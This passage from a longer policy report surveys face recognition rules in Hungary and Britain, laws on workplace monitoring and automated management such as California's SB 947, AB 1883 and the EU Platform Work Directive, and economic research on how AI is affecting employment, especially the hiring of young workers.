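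The line between "real-time" and later use is the main weak point. Police searching recorded footage for a suspect face lighter rules and can start the search before requesting approval, as long as they request it within 48 hours. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament allowed police to ban events that broke the country's rules on showing homosexuality to minors, and to use face recognition to identify people who attended and fine them up to 200,000 forints, about €500. An offence punished with such a small fine falls far below the four-year threshold. But Hungarian police normally send still pictures to a state institute for matching, so the government could argue that the use is not real-time. European rights groups replied that the act also counts short delays as real-time, to prevent evasion. Large crowds defied the ban on the Budapest Pride march that June. Police decided not to penalise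 those who took part, so the dispute never produced a test case over a fine, but people had to decide whether to march without knowing that they would not be fined.

### Britain's proposals

British police use live face recognition in public, which the EU forbids by default. Officers park a van with cameras in a busy street, scan passers-by and compare them with a watchlist prepared for the day. The Metropolitan Police immediately delete the biometric data of people who don't match. No act of Parliament deals specifically with live face recognition, so police rely on their general powers, data protection law and official guidance. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because its policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras.

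From December 2025 to February 2026, the Home Office consulted on a dedicated law. It asked how serious a crime should be before police can use face recognition, who should authorise the most intrusive uses, and whether police should be able to search other government photo collections, such as passports. It also proposed a single regulator to replace the current overlapping ones. The law would cover searches of recorded images as well as live cameras, avoiding the problem that arose in Hungary.

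In January 2026, before Parliament had set the rules for face recognition, the government promised in its policing plan to increase the number of face recognition vans from 10 to 50. Ministers can reasonably say that the vans help catch wanted people. But a force that has bought the vans and built its operations around them will have a strong reason to oppose strict limits, much as American police now oppose limits on cameras they use every day.

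## Limits on monitoring and automated management at work

Employers can watch people more closely than most police forces can, because workers spend the day on the employer's premises and equipment, and in most of the United States an employer needs no warrant or suspicion to record what they do there. Automated management is the use of software to hire, schedule, monitor, rate, discipline or dismiss workers, so these records can affect their pay and jobs.

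### From a scanner to a dismissal

A warehouse worker's handheld scanner can log every item she picks, so her employer knows how many she picks an hour, how many mistakes she makes and how long she pauses between scans. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger unions, says in *Federal AI legislation* that companies use such data to set quotas and decide whom to discipline. A delivery van may carry a camera and a GPS tracker, office software can log keystrokes, and call-centre software can transcribe each call and rate the agent's tone. An employer that supplies a chatbot can often read what its staff type into it.

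Software then turns the data into a score. Denise's target is 100 items an hour, or 800 in an eight-hour shift. One day a conveyor jams for 40 minutes. She picks 98 items an hour for the rest of the shift, about 719 in all, and the software scores her at 90%. If it had left out the jam, she would have scored 98%. Her employer counts anything under 95% as a failure, so she gets a warning, and a third warning in three months puts her on a list for dismissal. She may also lose a bonus or the shifts she prefers because of the score.

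The scanner counted items correctly, but the employer treated the count as a measure of effort. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), a staff analysis for Californian legislators, describes a similar real case. A company's AI cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, and some drivers lost bonuses as a result. Other scores may measure almost nothing. A hiring tool consistently gave the journalist Hilke Schellmann high marks when she read a Wikipedia entry aloud in German.

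Some products predict what workers will do or tell them what to do next. Perceptyx has offered managers a "Union Vulnerability Index" that flags groups likely to organise, and a hotel system called HoTSOS reorders housekeepers' tasks as guests check in. Software can also set pay. Legal scholar Veena Dubal's *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) describes how ride-hailing companies can use data on drivers' behaviour to pay them different amounts for similar work, which makes it hard for drivers to predict or check their daily earnings.

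### Effects on output, stress and injuries

Anna Milanez, Annikka Lemmens and Carla Ruggiu surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries for the OECD's *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (2025). About 90% of the American managers said their firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with about 40% in Japan. Some of these tools are fairly simple, so the figures do not show how many firms let software dismiss people. A 2025 ResumeBuilder survey, which supporters of California's bill cite, found that 60% of managers used AI for decisions about workers such as raises and layoffs, and that a fifth of those, or about 12% of all managers surveyed, let it decide without human input. ResumeBuilder is a careers website, and its poll is weaker evidence than the OECD's.

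Monitoring does not reliably make people work better. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (2022), Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and found that it slightly increased stress. Workers had better attitudes where employers monitored openly and less invasively, which is some support for laws that require notice. Monitoring has still helped some businesses. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff, which is easier to measure than effort. Theft fell by about a fifth and revenue rose by about 7%, mostly because existing staff behaved differently.

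Data from monitoring can also help workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an assistant, trained on the best agents' past conversations, that read their chats and suggested replies. Agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains among beginners, and fewer new agents quit. The company used the data for coaching. But the Economic Policy Institute cites a survey of call-centre workers in which about two-thirds said automated monitoring made their jobs more stressful, and most did not think it made their workplaces fairer.

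The National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, analysed federal records for warehouses with more than 1,000 workers and found that one in 15 Amazon employees had a recordable injury each year. It blames surveillance, automated discipline and shifting quotas. This is plausible because a picker who fears a warning may lift badly or skip a break. But the records do not measure quotas, and Amazon's warehouses differ from others in more than their software, so comparing them cannot show how many injuries the monitoring caused.

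### Limits on what employers collect

The broadest American proposal to restrict the collection of workers' data is the federal Stop Spying Bosses Act, which Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced with two colleagues on 18 June 2026. According to *Senators Markey and Schatz Introduce No Robot Bosses Act* (2026), from Markey's office, employers could collect and use only the data strictly necessary for legitimate purposes, and could not sell it. They could not use it to monitor union activity, political or religious views, immigration status or off-duty conduct. Workers could see and correct their data. The bill's effect would depend largely on what regulators and courts accepted as "strictly necessary". Denise's employer needs her scans to track its stock, so the bill might not stop the scanning, though it might stop the employer from timing her pauses.

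California's AB 1883, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict a worker's emotional state or to collect neural data (measurements of nervous system activity). The maximum penalty is $500 per violation. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) has the final text. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version would also have limited face recognition and inferences from the way people walk. A separate law, AB 1331, bans AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored it.

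In February 2025, the European Union banned AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, and not from the wording of an email. California's ban may also cover emails, because its definition of a surveillance tool includes tools that collect communications. Its safety exception is badly worded. The section "does not prohibit" using a tool "to ensure safety", so an employer could argue that it permits a camera that looks for angry staff. One argument for both bans is that the tools are unreliable. Call-centre workers of colour have reported bias in software that rates empathy, and a union official told a Senate forum that the systems fail to recognise some pronunciations.

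Illinois relies more on consent. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires written consent before an employer collects fingerprints or face scans, and lets workers sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional. Another Illinois law requires consent before AI analyses a video interview. Maryland also restricts face recognition, according to the trade publication HRKatha. Consent protects applicants less than it appears to, because those who refuse may not get the job.

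### Newsom's veto of SB 7

SB 7, by the Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, covered not only monitoring but also the decisions that follow from it. Employers would have had to notify workers before using an automated system for employment decisions. They could not have relied solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss a worker, or to "deactivate" one, as when a company such as Uber closes a driver's account. Workers could have requested the data used in such a decision. Californian legislators passed the bill in September 2025.

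Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October. In his message, in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he called the notice rule "unfocused" because it covered businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He also objected that the bill restricted useful practices, such as relying mainly on customer ratings to reward good employees. The California Privacy Protection Agency was about to issue rules that partly covered the same decisions, and he said the state should first see how well they worked.

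Employers had also objected to the cost. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, published an estimate of at least $524 million a year, and possibly more than $1 billion, assuming that only 2% of workers asked for their data. California has about 18 million payroll jobs, so that would mean at least 360,000 requests. If requests accounted for the whole cost, the lower estimate would imply up to $1,450 per request. That might be realistic for a small firm that has to search several systems by hand, but a large employer could automate most of that work.

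Newsom's objection to the notice rule was reasonable. If every scheduling program requires a notice, workers will get so many that they stop reading them. His argument for waiting was weaker, because the privacy agency's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, don't cover public employers, and give companies until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

### What California enacted in 2026

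McNerney's second attempt, SB 947, dropped the requirement for notice before use and the limit on customer ratings. Employers still opposed it. Trade associations told the committee that any misstep would bring costly litigation, and SHRM, the association of human resources managers, warned of extra paperwork. The Business Software Alliance (2026) still opposed it in late August. Legislators had already removed workers' right to sue, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. The last round of amendments removed deactivation, changed "worker" to "employee", and replaced the right to a year's data with a right to a description of it. Newsom signed the bill on the same day as AB 1883.

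The final text of *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers cannot rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the result, and the employer cannot use it if that person fails to corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must give the employee a plain-language notice with the decision, including a human contact. Once someone shows that an employer used software in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the software. The state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the law, with a $500 penalty per violation. A company that made 200 unreviewed dismissals would owe $100,000 if each counted as one violation, though a court could add punitive damages.

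Under SB 947, Denise would learn that software drove her dismissal and could ask for a description of her data. She would have no such rights over the lost bonus or worse shifts unless a court treated them as discipline. A van driver working as an independent contractor would have neither right. The law also leaves most prediction unregulated. The June version would have banned basing employment decisions on predictions of workers' behaviour, but the final one forbids employers only to "predict and take adverse action against" a worker for exercising legal rights. An employer would break the law by using a union index to choose whom to dismiss, but might not by using it to decide where to campaign against a union.

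"Primarily" is also undefined, and New York City's experience suggests that this matters. The city has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but only of tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided it did not apply to them. California's burden of proof should make it harder for employers to claim that the law does not apply to them, but only if someone brings a case.

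Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called California's new AI labor laws a breakthrough but said that much remained to be done (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*).

### Testing, explanations and appeals

The U.S. House of Representatives' *No Robot Bosses Act* (2025) would add most of what California left out. It would require employers to test a system for effectiveness and discrimination before using it, and to have it independently tested for bias every year and publish the results. Within seven days of a decision, the employer would have to explain how it used the software and provide a copy of the input data. A worker could appeal to someone other than the original reviewer, or opt out of automated management and have a human manager. The House text forbids relying "exclusively" on software, while the Senate version, according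 to EPIC, forbids relying on it "predominantly", which would be harder to evade.

The House bill, sponsored by Republican James Moylan of Guam, has been in committee since December 2025, according to LegiScan's *US HB6371* (2025). LegiScan's *US SB4833* (2026) shows the Senate bill in committee since June. Both will lapse in January. Unions and other groups have asked Congress to let states exceed the protections in any federal law, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation*. A preemptive federal law with weak worker protections could undo SB 947 before it takes effect.

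Illinois and Colorado based their approach on discrimination law. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, discipline or dismissal, and has required them to tell workers when they use AI for those decisions. Denise could not use that law against an inaccurate score unless the score also disadvantaged a protected group. Colorado's 2024 AI act was broader. It required impact assessments for software that makes important decisions, including those about employment, and gave people a chance to correct their data and appeal to a human where feasible. After businesses objected, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and Governor Jared Polis, who had signed it with reservations, pressed for a narrower replacement.

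The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close someone's account. Platforms must give written reasons for those decisions and for refusing to pay for a job, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. They cannot process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, collect data while people are not working, or predict whether they will join a union. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their systems affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part.

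| | California SB 947 | No Robot Bosses Act (House) | EU Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted, in force July 2027 | In committee | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| Who is covered | Employees | Employees, contractors and applicants, at firms with 11 or more | People working through platforms, including the self-employed |
| Notice before use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human role | Corroborates if software was the primary basis | Corroborates whenever the employer uses software's output | Decides on suspension and termination |
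| Explanation | Notice, plus a description of the data on request | Reasons and a copy of the data within 7 days | Written reasons |
| Appeal | None | To a different person | Reply within two weeks |

Union contracts can also limit monitoring and automated management, though most American workers have no union. The Communications Workers of America has negotiated limits on how often AT&T and Verizon monitor calls and on using recordings for discipline. SB 947 lets a union contract waive the bill's rules if the contract protects workers from algorithmic management in other ways.

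### Whether a human reviewer changes the outcome

All three laws in the table depend on a person checking the software's output, and there is good evidence that people often just approve it. Uber told Dutch judges that its staff reviewed decisions to deactivate drivers for suspected fraud. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that in several cases the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic, so the drivers could invoke the EU's existing right not to face important decisions made solely by machine.

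*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), an experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, shows how this happens even when reviewers are paying attention. They asked 528 people to choose job candidates with simulated AI recommendations, some racially biased. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, people chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the recommendations were severely biased, people followed them about 90% of the time. The detectives who confirmed false face recognition matches made a similar mistake because they looked at the evidence after seeing the software's match.

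More human discretion can also make decisions worse. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a computerised job test. The test led firms to hire workers who stayed about 15% longer, but managers who often overrode it hired workers who left sooner. A manager may override a score because of something it misses, such as a conveyor jam, or because they favour one worker.

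A useful reviewer therefore needs information that the software lacked and the authority to disagree with it. SB 947 gives the reviewer that authority by barring employers from using a score the reviewer finds inaccurate, but it does not require the reviewer to consider anything new. The reviewer may corroborate the score "using data that was collected or used to produce" it, so Denise's manager could open the scan log, see 719 items against a target of 800 and confirm the result. The bill's June version required an independent investigation, in which the manager might have asked her supervisor and heard about the jam. California's privacy rules set a higher standard for the businesses they cover, counting a human as involved only if that person knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and can change the decision. In a survey by the union National Nurses United,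 30% to 40% of nurses whose employers used AI said they could not override some of its assessments.

The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to employ enough trained reviewers with the power to override the software, and bars platforms from dismissing or disciplining them for using it. Reviewers need this protection because the software may be scoring them too, for instance on how many cases they close in an hour.

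Legislators could also require employers to report how often reviewers overturn a score. A rate near zero could mean that the software is nearly always right or that nobody is checking it. Regulators could find out which by having someone reinvestigate a random sample of dismissals without seeing the scores.

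## How automation affects jobs and what the data show

An employer that can measure a worker's tasks in detail may also be able to buy software that does them. Economists have a fairly simple theory of when such automation reduces the number of jobs, and since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 they have published dozens of studies of whether AI is already doing so. Most find little change in total employment, but several find that fewer young people are getting jobs in the occupations where AI is most useful. Economists disagree about how much of that decline is due to AI.

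### A job as a bundle of tasks

In the standard theory, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, a job is a bundle of tasks. A translator at an agency reads the client's brief, drafts the translation, checks technical terms, edits the draft and answers the client's questions. If a language model takes over the drafting, the agency needs fewer hours of work for each document. But the agency can also charge less, so clients order more documents, and each one still needs an editor and someone to answer questions. New tasks also appear, such as checking for mistakes that only a machine would make.

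Extra demand and new tasks have sometimes created more work than automation removed. According to the economist James Bessen, machines automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in the nineteenth century, yet the number of American weavers rose because people bought much more cloth once it was cheaper. David Autor and colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 did kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940.

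New tasks do not always make up for the work lost to automation. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that automation reduced US labour demand by about 0.5% a year between 1947 and 1987, and that new tasks raised it by about as much. Over the next 30 years, automation reduced demand by about 0.7% a year and new tasks raised it by only about 0.35%.

### When cheaper output saves jobs

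A rough formula shows what the result depends on. Suppose AI saves a share *s* of the hours needed to make each unit of output, and labour is a share *a* of the firm's costs. If the firm passes the whole saving on to customers, its price falls by about *as*. The elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, so output rises by about *eas*. Hours per unit have fallen by *s*, so total hours change by about

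*eas* − *s* = *s*(*ea* − 1)

Suppose AI saves an agency 20% of its hours and labour's share of its costs, *a*, is 60%, so the price falls by 12%. If the price elasticity of demand, *e*, is 0.5, orders rise by 6% and the agency needs about 14% fewer hours. If *e* is 2, orders rise by 24% and it needs about 4% more hours. Hours grow only if *e* is greater than 1/*a*, about 1.7 here.

Adding percentages like this works only for small changes. The exact change, if the elasticity is the same at every price, is (1 − *s*)(1 − *as*)^(−*e*) − 1. With labour still at 60% of costs, it gives these results:

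| Share of hours that AI saves | Change in total hours, *e* = 0.5 | Change in total hours, *e* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −15% | +3% |
| 50% | −40% | +2% |
| 80% | −72% | −26% |
| 90% | −85% | −53% |
| 100% | −100% | −100% |

In the right-hand column, the agency needs slightly more staff until AI does about half the work, and then far fewer. Steady employment today is therefore weak evidence about what will happen once AI can do nearly all of a job. The rough formula fails when AI can do every task. With *e* at 2, it predicts 20% more work, although translators would have nothing left to do.

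Both versions leave out the price of the AI and any savings the firm keeps as profit. Either one would mean a smaller price cut and fewer new orders. The versions also ignore changes in wages, new tasks, and the money that clients save on translation and spend on something else, which can create jobs in other industries. Elasticity usually changes over time too. Bessen found that American textile employment eventually fell because people had bought most of the cloth they wanted, so further price cuts no longer increased sales much.

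### Measuring exposure

Employers rarely keep reliable records of whether AI caused a dismissal, so most researchers compare occupations by their exposure, the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They had people and the language model GPT-4 judge whether AI could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. A task counts fully if a language model alone could do this, and half if the model would need extra software. A job with ten equally important tasks, four that count fully and two that count half, has a score of 0.5. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed workers.

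These scores do not measure job losses, since AI that halves the time a task takes may replace a worker or make the worker more valuable. They also date from 2023, when models were much weaker. Each occupation gets a single score, although employers change what they ask people to do.

AI companies' records show what people use AI for. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by type of work and by whether users hand over a task or work on it with the model. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic used this data to build a measure of "observed exposure", which gives full weight to tasks people hand over and half weight to tasks they share with the model. The measure is closer to real use than a list of what AI could do, but it covers only one company's customers, and conversation logs don't show whether anyone lost a job.

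Workers in exposed occupations use AI more, but exposure only loosely predicts use. In 2024 interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, only 12% used generative AI at work, with national shares ranging from under 3% to about a quarter (Henseke 2026, *From Exposure to Adoption*). Workers in exposed jobs were more likely to take it up if they had degrees or a say in how their workplace ran. In the United States, 26% of workers used it on the job in late 2024 and 43% in early 2026.

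### The youngest workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from the records of ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) matched millions of workers to scores of their occupations' exposure to AI and followed employment from before ChatGPT's release. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady.

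Brynjolfsson and colleagues updated the study in August 2026, with data through June, and chose a simpler headline measure. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and had grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. On the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened. The 16% and 19% figures come from different methods and do not form a trend. Estimates that adjust for firm-wide changes still point to a decline, but they now vary more with statistical choices.

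The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers left their jobs at a lower rate than before in both exposed and less exposed occupations, which does not fit the idea that firms are replacing existing staff with AI. Base pay in exposed jobs has barely diverged from pay elsewhere, although the data omit bonuses and shares.

The strongest sign that AI is involved comes from combining payroll records with the Anthropic index. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people tend to hand tasks over to Claude. It did not fall similarly in occupations where people mostly work alongside Claude, and workers over 40 in those occupations did slightly better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, and worse at what people learn from experience.

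The effect on total employment is small, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. Employment across all ages grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

### Interest rates, the pandemic and fewer hires everywhere

The main objection is that hiring slowed for reasons unrelated to AI, and that young people in office jobs happened to suffer most. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), economists at Google, found that job advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses in a US Census survey planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the following six months.

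The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which discourages firms from expanding. The unemployment rate for people aged 20 to 24 rose from 5.5% in spring 2023 to 8.2% in December 2025, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" economy, in which companies keep their staff but recruit few people, CIO Dive reports. This is hardest on people looking for their first job. In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute also attributes graduates' difficulties to low hiring, and notes that the information industry, where many expect AI to do the most damage, employs only 2.3% of young graduates.

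Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing exposed occupations with others that were similar in some other way. The table gives the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, for firms with records since 2018:

| Adjustment | Relative change, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
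| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Interest rates make almost no difference, because the occupations most sensitive to them include construction, which has little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

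Adjusting for education halves the estimate. If AI is best at the knowledge that universities teach, this adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. But if graduates are struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is more accurate. With all three adjustments, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

The pandemic also complicates the comparison. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the first 13 points of that fall as the end of a temporary boom, which had unwound by late 2022. The decline then continued for more than three years, even after interest rates had stabilised and begun to fall. A general hiring slowdown does not easily explain this later decline.

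Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the figures monthly, attributes the declines before 2024 mostly to causes other than AI. With the fullest set of adjustments, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. Most of these findings would fit a slowdown that began in 2022, with an added AI effect from around 2024.

### Government records and surveys

ADP's sample is not typical of the economy because it includes too many large firms and misses start-ups, since it follows only firms with continuous records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in ADP's data but only about 2 points in the survey, and the survey's gap was not statistically different from zero. Revisions to the survey's weights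 explain some of the difference, but the 19% figure probably overstates the gap nationally.

Other government data do show a decline. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used Census Bureau records that match workers to employers. In the most exposed industries, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, again because firms hired fewer of them. Interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the fall. Tucker found that hiring dropped almost immediately, which is hard to attribute to AI, since few firms were using ChatGPT within months of its launch.

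*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) compares university subjects. The researchers scored each subject's exposure by the jobs its recent graduates used to take, then followed the employment and earnings of later graduates. They found that initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13% for graduates of the most exposed subjects, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. This may explain why ADP's data show no fall in pay. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is not counted as a programmer, so that graduate's lower pay does not affect the figure for programmers.

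Unemployment figures can miss some effects of automation on graduates, because a graduate who takes a shop job counts as employed. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in unemployment among new American graduates in June, July and August 2026, whether compared with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking raised the rate by nearly two points but did not change that conclusion. Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that new graduates' unemployment could be the highest in years. Their unemployment rate was already high in early 2026, at 5.6%, up 1.6 points in three years, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

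One study finds that AI is creating jobs. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis compared local industries across American states to separate the effects of AI from whatever else was affecting a state or a sector. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* reports that where exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, output was about 7% higher and employment about 4% higher. In the formula, this is the case where *e* is large. This result and the ADP findings could both be true, because a growing software company can hire experienced engineers and no beginners.

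### Job advertisements, freelancers and Danish offices

Firms can also change the work without changing the number of workers. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, had a language model extract the tasks from 9.4 million American job advertisements published between January 2021 and June 2025 and judge which ones AI could speed up. The average exposure of advertised work to AI fell during 2023 and partly recovered afterwards. They calculate that, from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, about 52% of the decline came from firms advertising fewer exposed jobs, 39% from firms removing exposed tasks from similar jobs, and the rest from both happening together. Advertisements show what firms ask for, and some never lead to a hire, so the study cannot show how many people lost work.

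The clearest losses are among freelancers, whose clients can switch to AI with their next order. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), by Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu, found that advertisements for writing and coding work on a large freelancing website fell by 21% within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, relative to jobs that involve more manual skill. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found smaller effects on the website Upwork, where freelancers in exposed occupations got 2% fewer contracts and earned 5% less. Freelance jobs are often a single task, such as writing a product description, so the freelancer has nothing left to do once AI can handle it. These losses are therefore a poor guide to jobs with many tasks, though they may show what happens when AI can do all of them.

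Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots were widely used, but by 2024 they had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out large average effects. According to Henseke, about 8% of users said AI had created new tasks for them, and 17% said so in workplaces where employers promoted it. Users mostly spent the time they saved on other work.

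Humlum and Vestergaard later found that employment of young workers also fell in Danish occupations exposed to AI, but no more in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI than in others. This makes it harder to blame AI for the decline, because those workplaces should have cut back most if AI were replacing beginners. AI could still be responsible if employers stopped hiring because they expected it to improve, or if staff used it without encouragement, but both explanations are harder to test.

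Henseke's study of 35 countries also looked for changes in the tasks people did and found no clear effect. Most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024, when AI could do much less. An experiment with Microsoft's Copilot assistant found that office workers spent less time on email but did the same tasks as before.

According to the economics publication ProMarket, Swedish economist Magnus Lodefalk and colleagues found results similar to those of the American payroll study. They found little evidence that AI had reduced the total number of jobs, but they did find slower hiring of the youngest workers, especially in occupations exposed to AI that employ many young women.

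### What "no effect" can rule out

A study that finds no statistically significant effect may be too imprecise to detect one. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) calculated how large an effect such studies could have missed. They started from surveys of American workers, who spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI from late 2024 to mid-2026 and said it saved them between 1.4% and 2.2% of their hours, or about 0.35 hours per hour of use.

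Meng and Chen considered a worst case in which employers turned every hour saved with AI into lost employment. With roughly 160 million payroll jobs in the United States, that would mean a loss of between 2 and 3.5 million jobs. The Budget Lab at Yale, which tracks AI's effect on the national job market, has found no clear decline. But when Meng and Chen repeated its comparison, the results were compatible with a loss of up to 0.39 hours of employment for each hour of AI use, slightly more than the worst case of 0.36. Their version of a comparison by Chandar was compatible with a loss of up to 0.45 hours, against a worst case of 0.35. The data therefore cannot rule out that employers converted all the savings into job losses, but they are also compatible with no losses.

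The calculation assumes that people use AI in proportion to their occupation's observed exposure, and that employment responds the same way everywhere. Meng and Chen chose some of the details after seeing the results, which makes the exact bounds less reliable. But even without exact bounds, if AI has saved about 2% of hours so far, its effect on total employment should be small under almost any theory. The rough formula, with *e* at 0.5 and *a* at 0.6, gives a fall of 1.4%, which normal hiring and firing could easily hide.

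This helps explain why the studies seem to conflict. Those that average over all ages or whole occupations find little effect, as a 2% saving would suggest. Studies that use payroll and Census records to isolate people in their early twenties find a decline in employment and agree that it comes from fewer hires. The Dallas Fed found the same pattern in survey data, with only a slight effect on total unemployment. The studies still disagree about the cause, and none of their designs settles it, because firms did not adopt AI at random. Meng and Chen note that young workers in exposed occupations also fell behind after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, long before generative AI.

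### The figures for autumn 2026

*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000. Revisions also removed 78,000 jobs from the September and October totals. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, because about 178,000 people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. Hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, so the average worker's pay buys less.

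The November job numbers do not look like the start of mass job losses from AI. The largest losses were in leisure and hospitality, which lost 31,000 jobs, and transport and warehousing, which lost 13,000. Language models do little of the work in either sector. Manufacturing added 13,000 jobs, helped by spending on AI equipment. A single month is also weak evidence, because the margin of error on the monthly total is more than 100,000 jobs either way.

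The unemployment rate is a poor measure of displacement, though, because it leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work. Carl Weinberg, an economist at High Frequency Economics, read the report as a sign that nearly everyone who wants a job has one. But the same 4.0% would be much worse news if some of the people who left the labor force had given up after months of rejections, and the headline figures don't show whether they had.

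Payroll data show that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th consecutive month of decline, according to Richardson in *Canaries Dashboard*. Some of the weakness has spread to other jobs. Over the past year, the number of young women in the least exposed fifth of occupations fell by 3.6%, the Stanford lab reports, while the number of young men there grew by 1.1%.

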